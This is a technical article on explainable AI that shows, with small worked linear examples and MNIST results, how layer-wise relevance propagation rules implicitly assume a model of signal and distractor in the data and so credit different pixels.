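# Explanation rules as implicit generative models of the data: how the assumed input distribution decides which pixels receive relevance

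## Signal, distractor and the weights of a linear model

A relevance map divides the output of an image classifier among the pixels of the image. Each pixel's share is called its relevance, and the map is usually shown as a heatmap over the image. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposes the general principle that the relevances of all the pixels should add up, at least approximately, to the classifier's output. A positive output means that the classifier has detected an object, say a cat. Pixels with positive relevance then count as evidence for the cat, and pixels with negative relevance as evidence against it. An explanation rule is a procedure for computing these relevances.

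Many rules meet the requirement that the relevances add up, so choosing between them takes another criterion. Bach and colleagues constructed a deliberately poor rule that meets it, which gives every pixel a relevance of the same sign as the output, so that every pixel in a picture of a cat counts in favour of the cat. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) argued in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that each rule corresponds to a particular generative model of the data, meaning an account of how the inputs arise and which part of them relates to the predicted quantity. If that account is wrong for the data, relevance can go to the wrong pixels. Their argument starts from linear models, where one can check every step by hand.

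*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who trusts a cancer diagnosis because the relevance map marks tissue that also looks cancerous to a trained eye, and who might dismiss the model if the map marked something else. Other users hope to discover something new, such as an unsuspected combination of genes behind a disease. Others want to find something they can change, such as a medication in intensive care or the salary of a loan applicant. All of these users assume that a feature (one number in the input, such as a pixel's brightness) with high relevance is statistically related to what is being predicted. Even in a linear model, a large weight does not guarantee that relationship.

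### Two features, one of them empty

Suppose that an input x arises as

x = a y + d.

Here y is the quantity that the model should predict. The vector a is the pattern, the direction in which the input changes when y changes, and a y is the signal. The remainder d is the distractor, which is structured variation, often common to several features, that contains no information about y. Real data also contain unstructured noise. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the features, w·x = w1 x1 + w2 x2 + …, and its weight vector w is called the filter because it should let the signal through and keep the distractor out.

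The smallest useful example has two features:

x1 = y + e, x2 = e,

with y and e independent and both standard normal. The pattern is (1, 0), since a change in y moves only x1. The distractor is e times (1, 1), since a change in e moves both features equally. If y = 1 and e = 2, the signal is (1, 0), the distractor is (2, 2), and the input is their sum, (3, 2). The model receives only the sum.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used the same construction with brain recordings as the example. One channel picks up the brain activity of interest together with a strong heartbeat, and a second channel picks up the heartbeat alone.

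To find the best weights, put the generative model into the linear one:

w·x = y (w·a) + e (w·(1, 1)).

The right-hand side equals y for every value of e only if the weights satisfy two conditions. The first, w·a = 1, keeps the signal at its proper size and gives w1 = 1. The second, w·(1, 1) = 0, removes the distractor by making the filter orthogonal to it, and gives w2 = −w1. The only solution is w = (1, −1). For the input (3, 2), the output is 3 − 2 = 1, the correct value of y.

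So x2 receives a weight as large as that of x1, although it carries no information about y. The model needs both features to predict y with zero error. With x1 alone, the best prediction is x1/2, which gives 1.5 for the input (3, 2) and has a mean squared error of 1/2. With x2 alone, the best prediction is the average, 0, with an error of 1.

The weight on the empty feature can be larger than the weight on the informative one. If the second channel picks up the heartbeat at half strength, so that x2 = e/2, the best filter becomes (1, −2). The sign of the weight doesn't identify the empty feature either. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ on average in only one of two channels, but the noise in the channels is correlated. The best linear classifier puts a positive weight on the uninformative channel, twice as large as the weight on the informative one. Its output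 has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

Changing the signal has a much smaller effect. Suppose y also contributes to the second feature at half strength, so that the pattern is (1, 1/2), while the distractor is unchanged. The best filter becomes (2, −2), which is longer but points in the same direction. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* that, in general, the distractor largely determines the direction of the weight vector, and that nobody can recover the signal direction from the weights alone.

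The weights do show the signal when the data contain no distractor and the noise is independent across features and equally strong in all of them. The filter then cannot use one feature to cancel noise in another, so the shortest filter that satisfies w·a = 1 points along the pattern a. Whether a reader can interpret the weights as the signal therefore depends on the correlations in the data.

### Suppressors

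Statisticians use the term suppressor for a feature like x2, which is independent of the target but improves the prediction by helping to cancel a distractor in another feature. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008), in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, trace the idea to Paul Horst, who explored it in educational research in 1941. They also show that adding a suppressor to a regression raises the share of variance explained from r² to r²/(1 − q²), where r is the correlation between the informative feature and the target, and q is the correlation between the two features. In the running example, r² and q² are both 1/2, so the share rises from 1/2 to 1.

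Haufe and colleagues (2026) give an example involving age and blood pressure. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a reading that is ordinary in an old patient can be alarming in a young one. A good model corrects the reading for age and therefore gives age a substantial weight. Someone who reads the weights as a list of risk factors will wrongly conclude that age is one of them.

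Unlike suppressors, confounders have a statistical association with the target, though a spurious one. The standard example is a watermark that happens to appear mostly on pictures of one class. A model that relies on the watermark can fail without it. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, point out that explanation methods do not distinguish suppressors from confounders, although the two call for opposite judgments of the model. A hiring model with a weight on gender may be exploiting gender, or it may be removing the influence of gender from another feature.

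### From filters to patterns

Neuroimaging researchers ran into this problem before the people who explain image classifiers did. Electrical activity spreads through the head on its way to the electrodes of an electroencephalogram (EEG), so each electrode records a sum of contributions from different regions. This is close to the linear model above, and neighbouring electrodes share their distractors. Researchers had also begun to train linear classifiers on all the channels at once, because a combination of channels can cancel noise. Only accuracy matters for a brain–computer interface, but researchers also read the weights as maps of where in the brain a function resides. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such a map to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue as well as miss the right tissue.

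Their remedy is a formula that turns filters into patterns. Take a model that extracts one or more outputs ŝ from the data by ŝ = Wᵀx, with one filter in each column of W. Now look for a description in the opposite direction, x = A ŝ + ε, that rebuilds the data from the outputs and leaves a remainder ε uncorrelated with them. Haufe and colleagues proved that exactly one such description exists, with

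A = Cov(x) W Cov(ŝ)⁻¹.

The columns of A are the patterns. For a single output, x = a ŝ + ε, where the remainder ε is uncorrelated with ŝ. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ therefore gives Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = w·x, the left-hand side equals Cov(x) w. Each entry of the pattern a is thus proportional to the covariance between its feature and the output. Regressing each feature separately on the output gives the same pattern.

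In the running example, x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this covariance matrix by w = (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 for the first feature and 1 − 1 = 0 for the second. The output has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), with a zero entry for the suppressor, x2. Wilming and colleagues found the same in a family of two-feature problems with correlated Gaussian noise. The best classifier gives the suppressor a nonzero weight whenever the noise is correlated, but the suppressor's pattern entry is always zero.

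The same weights can correspond to a different pattern when the data are different. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard normal features and let the target be their difference. The best filter is again (1, −1), so the model is identical to the earlier one, and inspecting it cannot distinguish the two cases. But the pattern is now (1/2, −1/2), because both features vary with the target.

Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on simulated 64-channel recordings made up of 10 per cent signal, 60 per cent distractor and 30 per cent noise. Across 100 data sets, the filters of three variants of logistic regression correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76. After conversion, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99. The two better filters came from regularised training, which penalises large or numerous weights, but all the filters still put large weights on a corner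 of the grid that contained only the distractor. The true pattern is unknown in real EEG recordings, but the results can be checked against physics, because a single small source in the brain should produce a smooth field on the scalp. Such a source accounted almost perfectly for each of five converted patterns (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) and poorly for the filters (0.27 to 0.56).

The conversion is now routine in the field. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because raw weights can be nonzero for sources that only help cancel correlated noise. *Shared and unique brain network features* gives a version of the running example in which head movement is the distractor. One brain connection measures cognition minus motion, another measures motion alone, and a perfect predictor of cognition weights them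 equally.

A pattern describes the model's output, so any distractor left in the output also affects the pattern. Suppose that training had stopped early and left the weights at (1, −1/2). The output is then y + e/2, and the conversion gives the pattern (1.2, 0.4), with a third as much on x2 as on x1. This pattern correctly describes the output, which varies with the distractor, but it is a poor guide to where y appears in the data. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, as Haufe and colleagues note, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each feature with the target, which can be computed without training a model. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extend patterns to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They insist on using the model's output instead of the true label, because with the label the result would explain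 the task and not the model. In the least-squares case, both choices give the same pattern up to scale.

### Function, signal and attribution

The model does depend on x2, since raising x2 by one lowers the output by one. In that sense, x2 arguably deserves its relevance. Kindermans and colleagues accounted for this in 2017 by distinguishing three things that a visualization of a model can show.

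The first is the function, the operation that maps input to output. For a linear model this is the filter, here (1, −1), so x2 is included. The second is the signal, the part of this input that varies with the output. It equals the pattern times the output, here (1, 0). The third is the attribution, the contribution of each component of the signal to the output. Multiplying the signal by the filter feature by feature gives 1 × 1 = 1 for x1 and 0 × (−1) = 0 for x2.

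Signal and attribution coincide here only because of the units. If x1 were recorded in units that made its values ten times as large, the filter would become (0.1, −1) and the signal (10, 0), but the attribution would still be (1, 0). The signal is in the units of the input, while the attribution is in the units of the output. Only the attribution is a relevance map in the sense of Bach and colleagues, because its shares add up to the output.

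Another candidate is to multiply the filter by the whole input instead of by the signal. The shares are then 3 for x1 and −2 for x2, which also add up to 1. The distractor (2, 2) contributes to both shares with opposite signs and cancels only in the sum. Both maps describe the same model at the same input, but they differ in how much of (3, 2) counts as signal.

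## How each relevance rule assumes a model of the data

In a neural network, the question of how much of the input counts as signal comes up again at every neuron, because each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, like the linear model above. Most image classifiers then apply a rectifier (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The neurons form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next.

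Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, goes through these layers backwards. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to its output. Each neuron then divides its relevance among its inputs, and an input that feeds several neurons receives a share from each. Repeating this down to the pixels gives the relevance map. Every neuron passes on exactly as much relevance as it received, so the map adds up to the output. Bach and colleagues presented the method as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, which leaves open how each neuron divides its relevance.

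The main example is a rule that divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each input added to the weighted sum. An input x_i with weight w_i receives the fraction x_i w_i / (x1 w1 + x2 w2 + …). In a network with hidden neurons h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2) and output 2 h1 + h2, the input (3, 2) gives h1 = 1, h2 = 2 and an output of 4. Each hidden neuron added 2 to the output, so each has a relevance of 2. The inputs added 3 and −2 to h1, for a total of 1, so x1 receives 6 and x2 receives −4 from h1. All of h2's relevance goes to x2, so the map is (6, −2), which adds up to 4.

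### Root points and distractors

Other proportions would also add up to 4. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, looked for a principle behind the choice, which until then had been mostly heuristic. They used a Taylor expansion, which describes a function near a reference point by its value there plus its slope times the distance from that point. Their reference is a root point x0, an input for which the neuron's weighted sum is zero. Since w·x0 = 0,

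w·x = w·(x − x0) = w1 (x1 − x01) + w2 (x2 − x02) + …

Each term on the right belongs to one input. Dividing by the total turns the terms into fractions, and multiplying by the neuron's own relevance R gives the amounts to pass down:

w ⊙ (x − x0) / (w·x) × R,

where ⊙ means multiplication feature by feature. Many neurons also add a constant, the bias, to their sum. One can treat it as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, so the formula doesn't change.

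Montavon and colleagues illustrated a good root point with a picture of a building among trees. The root point is the same picture with the building blurred and the surroundings untouched, so the difference x − x0 contains only the building. This comes close to separating signal from distractor, but they derived their actual rules from the range of values the inputs can take. Kindermans and colleagues argued in 2016 that the choice of root point should depend on the generative model of the data instead.

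Kindermans and colleagues stated in 2017 that selecting a root point amounts to estimating the distractor. This follows from the two conditions on a good filter, w·a = 1 and w·d = 0. The second condition makes the distractor d a root point. If x0 = d, then x − x0 is the signal a y, and the formula produces the correct attribution, w ⊙ a y. With any other root point, the shares still add up to y, but the formula uses x0 as the distractor and x − x0 as the signal.

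In the running example, w = (1, −1), so the root points are all the inputs with equal features, (t, t). For the input (3, 2), the formula gives

(3 − t, t − 2).

The true distractor is (2, 2), and t = 2 gives the correct relevance, (1, 0). Any two numbers that add up to 1 correspond to some value of t, so the model and the input are consistent with every division of the output.

A rule needs a way of finding x0 for every neuron and every input. Montavon and colleagues start at x and move in a chosen direction v until the weighted sum reaches zero. The step from x0 to x is then v (w·x)/(w·v), and input i receives the fraction

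v_i w_i / (v1 w1 + v2 w2 + …).

Setting the step equal to the signal a y gives the pattern that the rule implies, a = v/(w·v), which does not depend on the length of v. This correspondence comes from the 2016 paper, and each rule below is a choice of v.

### The z-rule: everything is signal

The z-rule, the proportional division of Bach and colleagues, results from moving straight towards the origin, v = x. The root point and the implied distractor are then both 0, and the implied pattern is x/(w·x). For (3, 2) the relevance is again (3, −2), which includes contributions of 2 and −2 from the actual distractor. In 2017 Kindermans and colleagues attributed the noise in z-rule maps to such contributions.

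For y = 1, the z-rule assigns relevance (1 + e, −e) to x1 and x2, so the split between them depends only on e. With e = 2 the relevance is (3, −2), and x2 looks like evidence against the prediction. With e = −2 it is (−1, 2), and x2 looks like strong evidence for the prediction, although y and the output are 1 in both cases. Averaged over many inputs with y = 1, the relevance would be (1, 0) because e has a mean of zero, but a relevance map shows only one input.

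The z-rule is right when the data contain no distractor. This is a strict condition for the linear generative model. That model has one pattern for the whole data set, so every input would have to be a multiple of the same vector. But the pattern x/(w·x) differs from one input to the next, so the 2016 paper describes the assumption more loosely, as data without noise in which all input directions are informative. It adds that the assumption is safer in a network's upper layers, where earlier work by Montavon and others had found less noise, and should be used with care near the pixels.

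In a ReLU network, the z-rule is equivalent to multiplying each pixel by the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. Kindermans and colleagues prove this layer by layer. Assume that the relevance of an active neuron j equals its activation times the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The z-rule divides this relevance by the neuron's weighted sum, which equals the activation for an active ReLU, so the two cancel. Input k then receives from j the gradient at j, times the weight from k to j, times x_k. By the chain rule, adding over all the neurons that k feeds gives x_k times the gradient at k. The assumption holds at the output, where the gradient is 1, so it holds at every layer down to the pixels. In the small network above, the output near (3, 2) equals 2 (x1 − x2) + x2, so the gradient is (2, −1), and multiplying by the input gives (6, −2) again.

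The equality depends on the rectifier. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) showed that the ε-rule, which is the z-rule with a small number ε added to the denominator to prevent division by zero, replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of its output to its input. For a ReLU, the slope and the ratio are equal. A sigmoid has an output of 0.5 at an input of 0, so the ratio can become extremely large for small inputs, and in the paper's tests the relevance then concentrated on a few features.

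For a whole ReLU network, the z-rule therefore implies that the signal is the original image. A pixel coded as 0 receives no relevance regardless of its gradient, which matters for handwritten digits on a black background. The map is still a valid decomposition of what the network computes at this input. Kindermans and colleagues accept this and object only to reading the map as a picture of the signal.

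### The w²-rule: the signal lies along the weights

Montavon and colleagues proposed the w²-rule for inputs that can take any real value. The rule uses the root point nearest to x. The shortest path from x to the plane w·x = 0 runs along w, so v = w, and input i receives the fraction w_i² / (w_1² + w_2² + …) of the relevance. The implied pattern is w/(w·w), so the features change along w when y changes.

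For (3, 2), the implied signal is (0.5, −0.5), the implied distractor is (2.5, 2.5), and the relevance is (0.5, 0.5), so the suppressor x2 receives half of the output. The rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in the same fractions whatever their values. In a network, the maps still differ between images because the relevance that arrives at each neuron differs.

The w²-rule is right when the distractor is orthogonal to the signal. Data of this kind exist for the same filter:

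x1 = y/2 + e, x2 = −y/2 + e.

The pattern is now (1/2, −1/2), at right angles to the distractor direction (1, 1), and the best filter is still (1, −1). The input (3, 2) comes from y = 1 and e = 2.5, so the correct relevance is (0.5, 0.5). This covers the earlier case of two independent features with their difference as the target, where e is their average. The same model at the same input therefore has the correct relevance (1, 0) in one data set and (0.5, 0.5) in another.

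Which point is nearest also depends on the units. With x1 in the finer units of the earlier example, where the filter is (0.1, −1), the w²-rule gives x1 about 0.01 and x2 about 0.99. The z-rule's map and the correct relevance stay the same. This matters less for pixels, which share a unit, than for a table of blood pressures and ages.

In the upper layers of a ReLU network, many inputs to a neuron are exactly zero, but the w²-rule still sends relevance to them. Kindermans and colleagues therefore proposed the w+ variant, which sets the entries of v to zero wherever the input is zero and otherwise keeps v = w. The two rules give the same result at (3, 2), but at (3, 0), which comes from y = 3 and e = 0, the w²-rule gives (1.5, 1.5) and the w+ variant gives (3, 0). Both rules make the same assumption about the data for the active inputs. According to the 2016 paper, anyone who reads the bare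 gradient as a map of the signal also makes this assumption, including users of saliency maps, which display the gradient, and of the deconvnet, a related visualization.

### The a-rule: a direction learned from data

The rules so far take v from the input or from the weights. Neither contains the correlations between features, which distinguish the two data sets that share the filter (1, −1). For the a-rule, Kindermans and colleagues applied neuroimaging's filter-to-pattern conversion to single neurons. They regressed each input on the neuron's weighted sum before the rectifier and used the coefficients as v. In the running example, this puts the root point at (2, 2). The resulting relevance is correct in both data sets: (1, 0) in the running example and (0.5, 0.5) in the one with the orthogonal distractor.

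The a-rule is right when the weighted sum recovers y, the signal depends linearly on y, and the distractor is uncorrelated with y. The 2016 formula also needs features with a mean of zero. It is

a = wᵀXXᵀ / (wᵀXXᵀw),

with one observed input in each column of X, and this is a regression without an intercept. If y and e both had a mean of 1 instead of 0, it would give the pattern (1.5, 0.5) and the relevance (1.5, −0.5), so the suppressor would receive relevance again. Activations that come out of a ReLU are never negative and generally have positive means, so the problem is a practical one. The covariance formula of the 2017 paper avoids it.

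For a single neuron, the a-rule's fractions are the same for every input, a drawback it shares with the w²-rule. The a+ rule is the adaptive version. When the neuron's inputs come from a ReLU layer, it keeps only the active ones and rescales the direction so that the fractions still add up to 1. The a-rule and the a+ rule both treat each neuron separately, which Kindermans and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. Their successor, PatternAttribution, also treats neurons separately.

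### Rules from the range of the inputs

Montavon and colleagues derived two more rules for inputs with a restricted range. The 2016 paper omits them for lack of space, but the step from v to the implied pattern is the same for them.

The z+ rule is for inputs that are never negative, such as the outputs of a ReLU layer. Moving towards the nearest root point could make an input negative, so the rule shrinks only the inputs with positive weights, all in the same proportion (v_i = x_i where the weight is positive and v_i = 0 elsewhere). Inputs with negative weights receive no relevance, and the others share it in proportion to x_i w_i. The rule therefore assumes that inputs with negative weights contain only distractor, and that the same fraction of every positively weighted input is signal. That fraction is the neuron's total sum divided by the sum of its positive terms.

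At (3, 2), the total is 1 and the positive terms add up to 3. A third of x1 counts as signal, the implied distractor is (2, 2), and the relevance is (1, 0). This is correct, but only because the suppressor happens to have a negative weight. Let the distractor enter the two features with opposite signs instead:

x1 = y − e, x2 = e.

The best filter is now (1, 1). With y = 3 and e = 2, the input is (1, 2). The pattern is still (1, 0), so the correct relevance is (3, 0), which is what the a-rule gives. The z+ rule gives (1, 2), assigning two thirds of the output to the second feature, which contains no information about y.

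In this example, no rule that requires a permitted root point could have done better. When all the weights are positive, the only non-negative root point is (0, 0). The true distractor is (−2, 2), which is not a permitted input. A distractor is one component of the data, so it doesn't have to be a possible input by itself.

The second rule, which Montavon and colleagues call the z^B-rule, is for inputs with a lower and an upper bound, such as pixels, which range from black to white. Its direction points from the least favourable permitted image to the actual one. In the least favourable image, every pixel with a positive weight has its lowest value and every pixel with a negative weight has its highest. Each pixel's share is proportional to the size of its weight times its distance from its least favourable value. The rule therefore assumes that all pixels move away from the least favourable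 image in step as y increases.

The features in the running example have no bounds, but suppose they ranged from −5 to 5. The distances would be 8 for x1 and 3 for x2, so the relevance would be (8/11, 3/11), or about (0.73, 0.27). With a range from −3 to 3, it would be about (0.86, 0.14). The suppressor's share thus depends on the range of the pixel scale, which is unrelated to y. As the range widens, each feature's share approaches the size of its weight divided by the sum of the sizes, which is one half for both features here. Older methods for ranking the inputs of a neural network used the sizes of the weights in a similar way.

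The γ-rule from later work lies between the z-rule and the z+ rule. It multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance, so γ = 0 gives the z-rule and a very large γ approaches the z+ rule. For (3, 2), the rules remove these distractors:

| Rule | Implied distractor | Implied signal | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | (0, 0) | (3, 2) | (3, −2) |
| γ, with γ = 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
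| a | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z+ | (2, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| z^B, range −5 to 5 | (2.27, 2.27) | (0.73, −0.27) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| w² | (2.5, 2.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Montavon and colleagues judged rules by whether the relevances add up to the output and none are negative. They proved that the w²-, z+- and z^B-rules meet both requirements for a one-layer network with no positive biases, as long as the inputs lie in the range each rule is meant for. They acknowledged that the requirements are too weak to single out a rule, because giving all the relevance to the first pixel of every image could also meet them. In the running example, the requirements allow any t between 2 and 3.

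The second requirement is an assumption about the data. The correct relevance of a feature is its weight times its pattern entry times y, so when y is positive, the relevance is negative whenever the weight and pattern entry have opposite signs. In the earlier variant with the pattern (1, 1/2) and the filter (2, −2), the correct relevance for y = 1 is (2, −1), which no rule restricted to positive relevance can produce. Ancona and colleagues also reported that the assumption of no negative evidence failed on their tasks.

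In their first experiment, Montavon and colleagues trained a one-layer network with 400 hidden neurons to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 that appears next to a distractor, a digit from 4 to 9. All their methods put most of the relevance on the digit to be detected. The w²-rule produced blurred maps that were not perfectly aligned with the digits, while the z^B-rule's maps were also blurred but well aligned. This is encouraging, but the task is fairly easy for the rules because the signal and the distractor occupy different pixels within any one image. The hard case in the running example is a distractor that overlaps the signal.

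The same authors compared their rules with the αβ-rule of Bach and colleagues, which weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β and becomes the z+ rule when α = 1 and β = 0. No setting was best in every case. With α = 2 and β = 1, the maps were good for one large image classifier (CaffeNet), too sparse for another (GoogleNet), and full of negative relevance for the digits. Such differences would be expected if each setting suits only some data, although the networks also differed.

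*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) planted known signals in synthetic biological networks and applied several rules to the same classifiers, which predicted almost perfectly. With the ε- and γ-rules, the node with the highest relevance always belonged to the planted signal, and about 93 to 98 per cent of the relevance fell on the signal's nodes. With the αβ- and z+ rules, the highest-relevance node belonged to the signal only about 60 to 64 per cent of the time, and the signal's nodes received 55 to 67 per cent of the relevance. The z+ rule therefore did worse than the ε-rule, although in the running example only the z+ rule is correct. All the rules had trouble when the signal was sparse.

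Users often combine rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes applying different rules to different layers and reports that the resulting maps are more faithful to the model than those of any single rule. In the terms of the 2016 paper, such a combination assumes different data models at different depths. This can be reasonable, for instance if the upper layers contain less distractor.

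### Sixt and Landgraf's objections

The argument so far concerns one neuron at a time. In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the Taylor expansion applied through many layers and concluded that the theory can't support the maps it is supposed to justify.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its output is a weighted sum of the pixels whose weights change only when a neuron switches on or off. A linear region is a connected set of inputs with the same gradient. A first-order Taylor expansion is exact inside one region, but across a border the error can be any size. The root point therefore has to lie in the same linear region as the input. Deep networks have many small regions, and one reason for working layer by layer was to avoid this restriction. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't avoid it, because the permitted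 region for a layer's root point is never larger than the linear region of the part of the network above that layer.

They distinguished between root points that stay fixed when the input changes slightly and root points that move with it. If the root points of all layers stay fixed, the procedure reduces to the gradient at the input times x − x0, plus the relevance at x0. With x0 = 0 and no relevance there, this is gradient times input, which is also what the z-rule gives. Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient, which can be noisy in deep networks.

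Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could justify any relevance map by choosing suitable root points that vary with the input. Suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are neurons with another layer below them. The relevance of x1 is x1 − t, and the next step down has to expand this expression in turn. If t is fixed at 2, the relevance of x1 depends on x1 alone. Under the a-rule the root point is (x2, x2), so t = x2, and the relevance of x1 is x1 − x2, which falls when x2 rises. Both choices give (1, 0) at the input (3, 2), but they pass different slopes to the layer below. The theory doesn't limit how t may vary with the input, so it doesn't limit these slopes either.

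The rules used in practice avoid these slopes through an approximation. Montavon and colleagues treat each neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant. The constant cancels in the fractions, so the formula for one neuron applies in every layer. But the constant depends on the rest of the network and therefore on the input. At best it is constant within a linear region, and nothing in the rules keeps the root points in that region.

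Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a random, untrained network with three layers of ten neurons. They computed root points for 1,000 random inputs and compared the gradients at the input and at the root point, which must be equal if both points lie in the same region. All four rules they tried (z, γ, w² and z+) failed for some inputs. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, the gradients matched in only 38.7 per cent of cases, and in 13.85 per cent the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so the step between them could not explain the output. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for being in the same region, so the share of root points in the same region as their inputs may be even lower than 38.7 per cent. Failures in an untrained network are enough to refute a general claim, but they don't show how often the rules fail in trained classifiers. Sixt and Landgraf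 expect the problem to be worse in larger networks, which have more regions. *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) starts from the same problem and tries to choose better root points.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found in *When Explanations Lie* that the maps of many propagation methods do not depend on the parameters of the later layers. This happens with the z+ rule because all its fractions are positive, so relevance mixes on the way down. Suppose that each layer has two neurons, and each neuron passes 60 per cent of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40 per cent to the other. After three layers, relevance that started entirely on the left is 50.4 per cent left and 49.6 per cent right, and relevance that started entirely on the right is split the other way round. The output class determines only where relevance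 starts, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" come out nearly the same.

Sixt and Landgraf found this behaviour even where the maps looked excellent. Arras and others had reported that the z+ rule highlights the right objects in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained such a network to an accuracy of 93.47 per cent and compared 1,000 maps. The map did not visibly change when they asked for an explanation of a wrong answer instead of the right one, but it did when they changed the question. In this architecture, the question enters before the last layers and affects which image locations become active, so the rule can pick out the right object without any information about the answer.

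The correspondence between rules and data models still holds for a single neuron. It follows exactly from w·x0 = 0 and the requirement that the shares add up, and Sixt and Landgraf's paper also contains the formula with the direction v. Their complaint that the theory does not determine the root point agrees with Kindermans and colleagues, who wrote in 2017 that infinitely many rules satisfy the constraints. Sixt and Landgraf distrust the theory for this reason, while Kindermans and colleagues respond by estimating the distractor from data. This provides a criterion for choosing a rule, which the Taylor expansion does not.

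For a deep network the correspondence is weaker. A rule implies a data model for each neuron's inputs, and above the first layer those inputs are activations, not pixels. Chaining these models does not generally produce a single generative model of images, except under the z-rule, which treats the whole image as signal. The network may also respond differently to the estimated signal alone than to the full image, because removing the distractor may switch other neurons on or off. A better data model at each neuron does not make the map depend on the class. PatternAttribution learns its directions from data, but it is among the methods whose maps Sixt, Granz and Landgraf found to be independent of the later layers.

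## Noisy handwritten digits: which pixels each rule credits

Kindermans and colleagues (2016) tested their theory on MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They scaled the pixels so that the black background is 0 and full white ink is 1, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ between 0 and 0.8. The classifier had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU neurons and ten outputs, one score per digit. The relevance calculation started from these scores, before a softmax turned them into probabilities.

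The paper compared maps from the gradient (the saliency map), the z-rule, the w+ rule and the a+ rule. For a handwritten 4, the z-rule's map was very crisp when the input had no noise, but got steadily worse as noise increased. The gradient map roughly followed the shape of the digit. It had a good deal of background noise but remained fairly stable, which the paper interprets as a sign that the network keeps using the same pixels. The w+ and a+ maps also changed much less than the z-rule's. The w+ rule gave positive relevance to the entire image, while the a+ rule concentrated relevance in the centre, where the digits differ most.

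The gradient and the a+ rule both marked the gap between the two upright strokes at the top of the 4 and the empty space at the bottom, where ink would turn the 4 into a 9 or an 8. For other digits, at σ = 0.2, the z-rule again gave almost no relevance to anything outside the digit, while the other three rules gave a lot. The a+ rule even marked the black regions beside the digit as more important than the digit itself.

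### A stroke, a gap and a border pixel

A linear model with three pixels reproduces most of these differences. Let x_s be a pixel on the stem of a 4, x_g a pixel in the gap at the top, and x_b a pixel at the border of the image. A 9 has ink on the stem and in the gap, so a clean 4 is (1, 0, 0) and a clean 9 is (1, 1, 0). The model

output = x_s − x_g + 0.2 x_b

gives 1 for every 4 and 0 for every 9. The stem is the same in both digits and only supplies the constant 1. The weight of 0.2 on the border pixel is arbitrary. In gradient training, each change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so a pixel that is always 0 leaves its weight at the random starting value.

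The z-rule multiplies each pixel by its weight, which gives (1, 0, 0) for the 4. All the relevance goes to the stem, which cannot distinguish a 4 from a 9. The gap does distinguish them, but it gets no relevance because its value is 0. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, describe the same effect with a black ball on a white background. If black is coded as 0, a map multiplied by the input can never highlight the ball. They also point out that some of the sharpness of such maps may come from the image, since an edge in the image becomes an edge in the map even where the gradient has none. The 2016 paper likewise attributes part of the z-rule's crispness to the zeros in the background.

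The w²-rule divides the output in proportion to the squared weights alone, here 1, 1 and 0.04, so the stem and the gap each receive 0.49 and the border pixel 0.02. In a network, every pixel with a nonzero weight to an active hidden neuron receives some relevance, and squares are never negative, so the relevance is positive over the whole image. The w+ variant leaves out inputs that are exactly zero, but hardly any are once noise is added. For a noise-free image the formula would exclude the whole background, so the paper's description fits the noisy images better.

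Another gradient-based map, the squared gradient, also put considerable relevance on the border pixels in Montavon and colleagues' two-digit experiment, although those pixels contain no information.

A learned direction depends on how each pixel varies with the output. Over a data set of clean 4s and 9s, the stem and border pixels never vary, so their covariance with the output is zero. The gap pixel goes down by 1 whenever the output goes up by 1. The pattern is therefore (0, −1, 0), and multiplying it by the weights and the output gives (0, 1, 0), with all the relevance on the gap. This is a small-scale version of the a+ result. The rule credits places where ink would have changed the score, and many of those places are black in any one digit.

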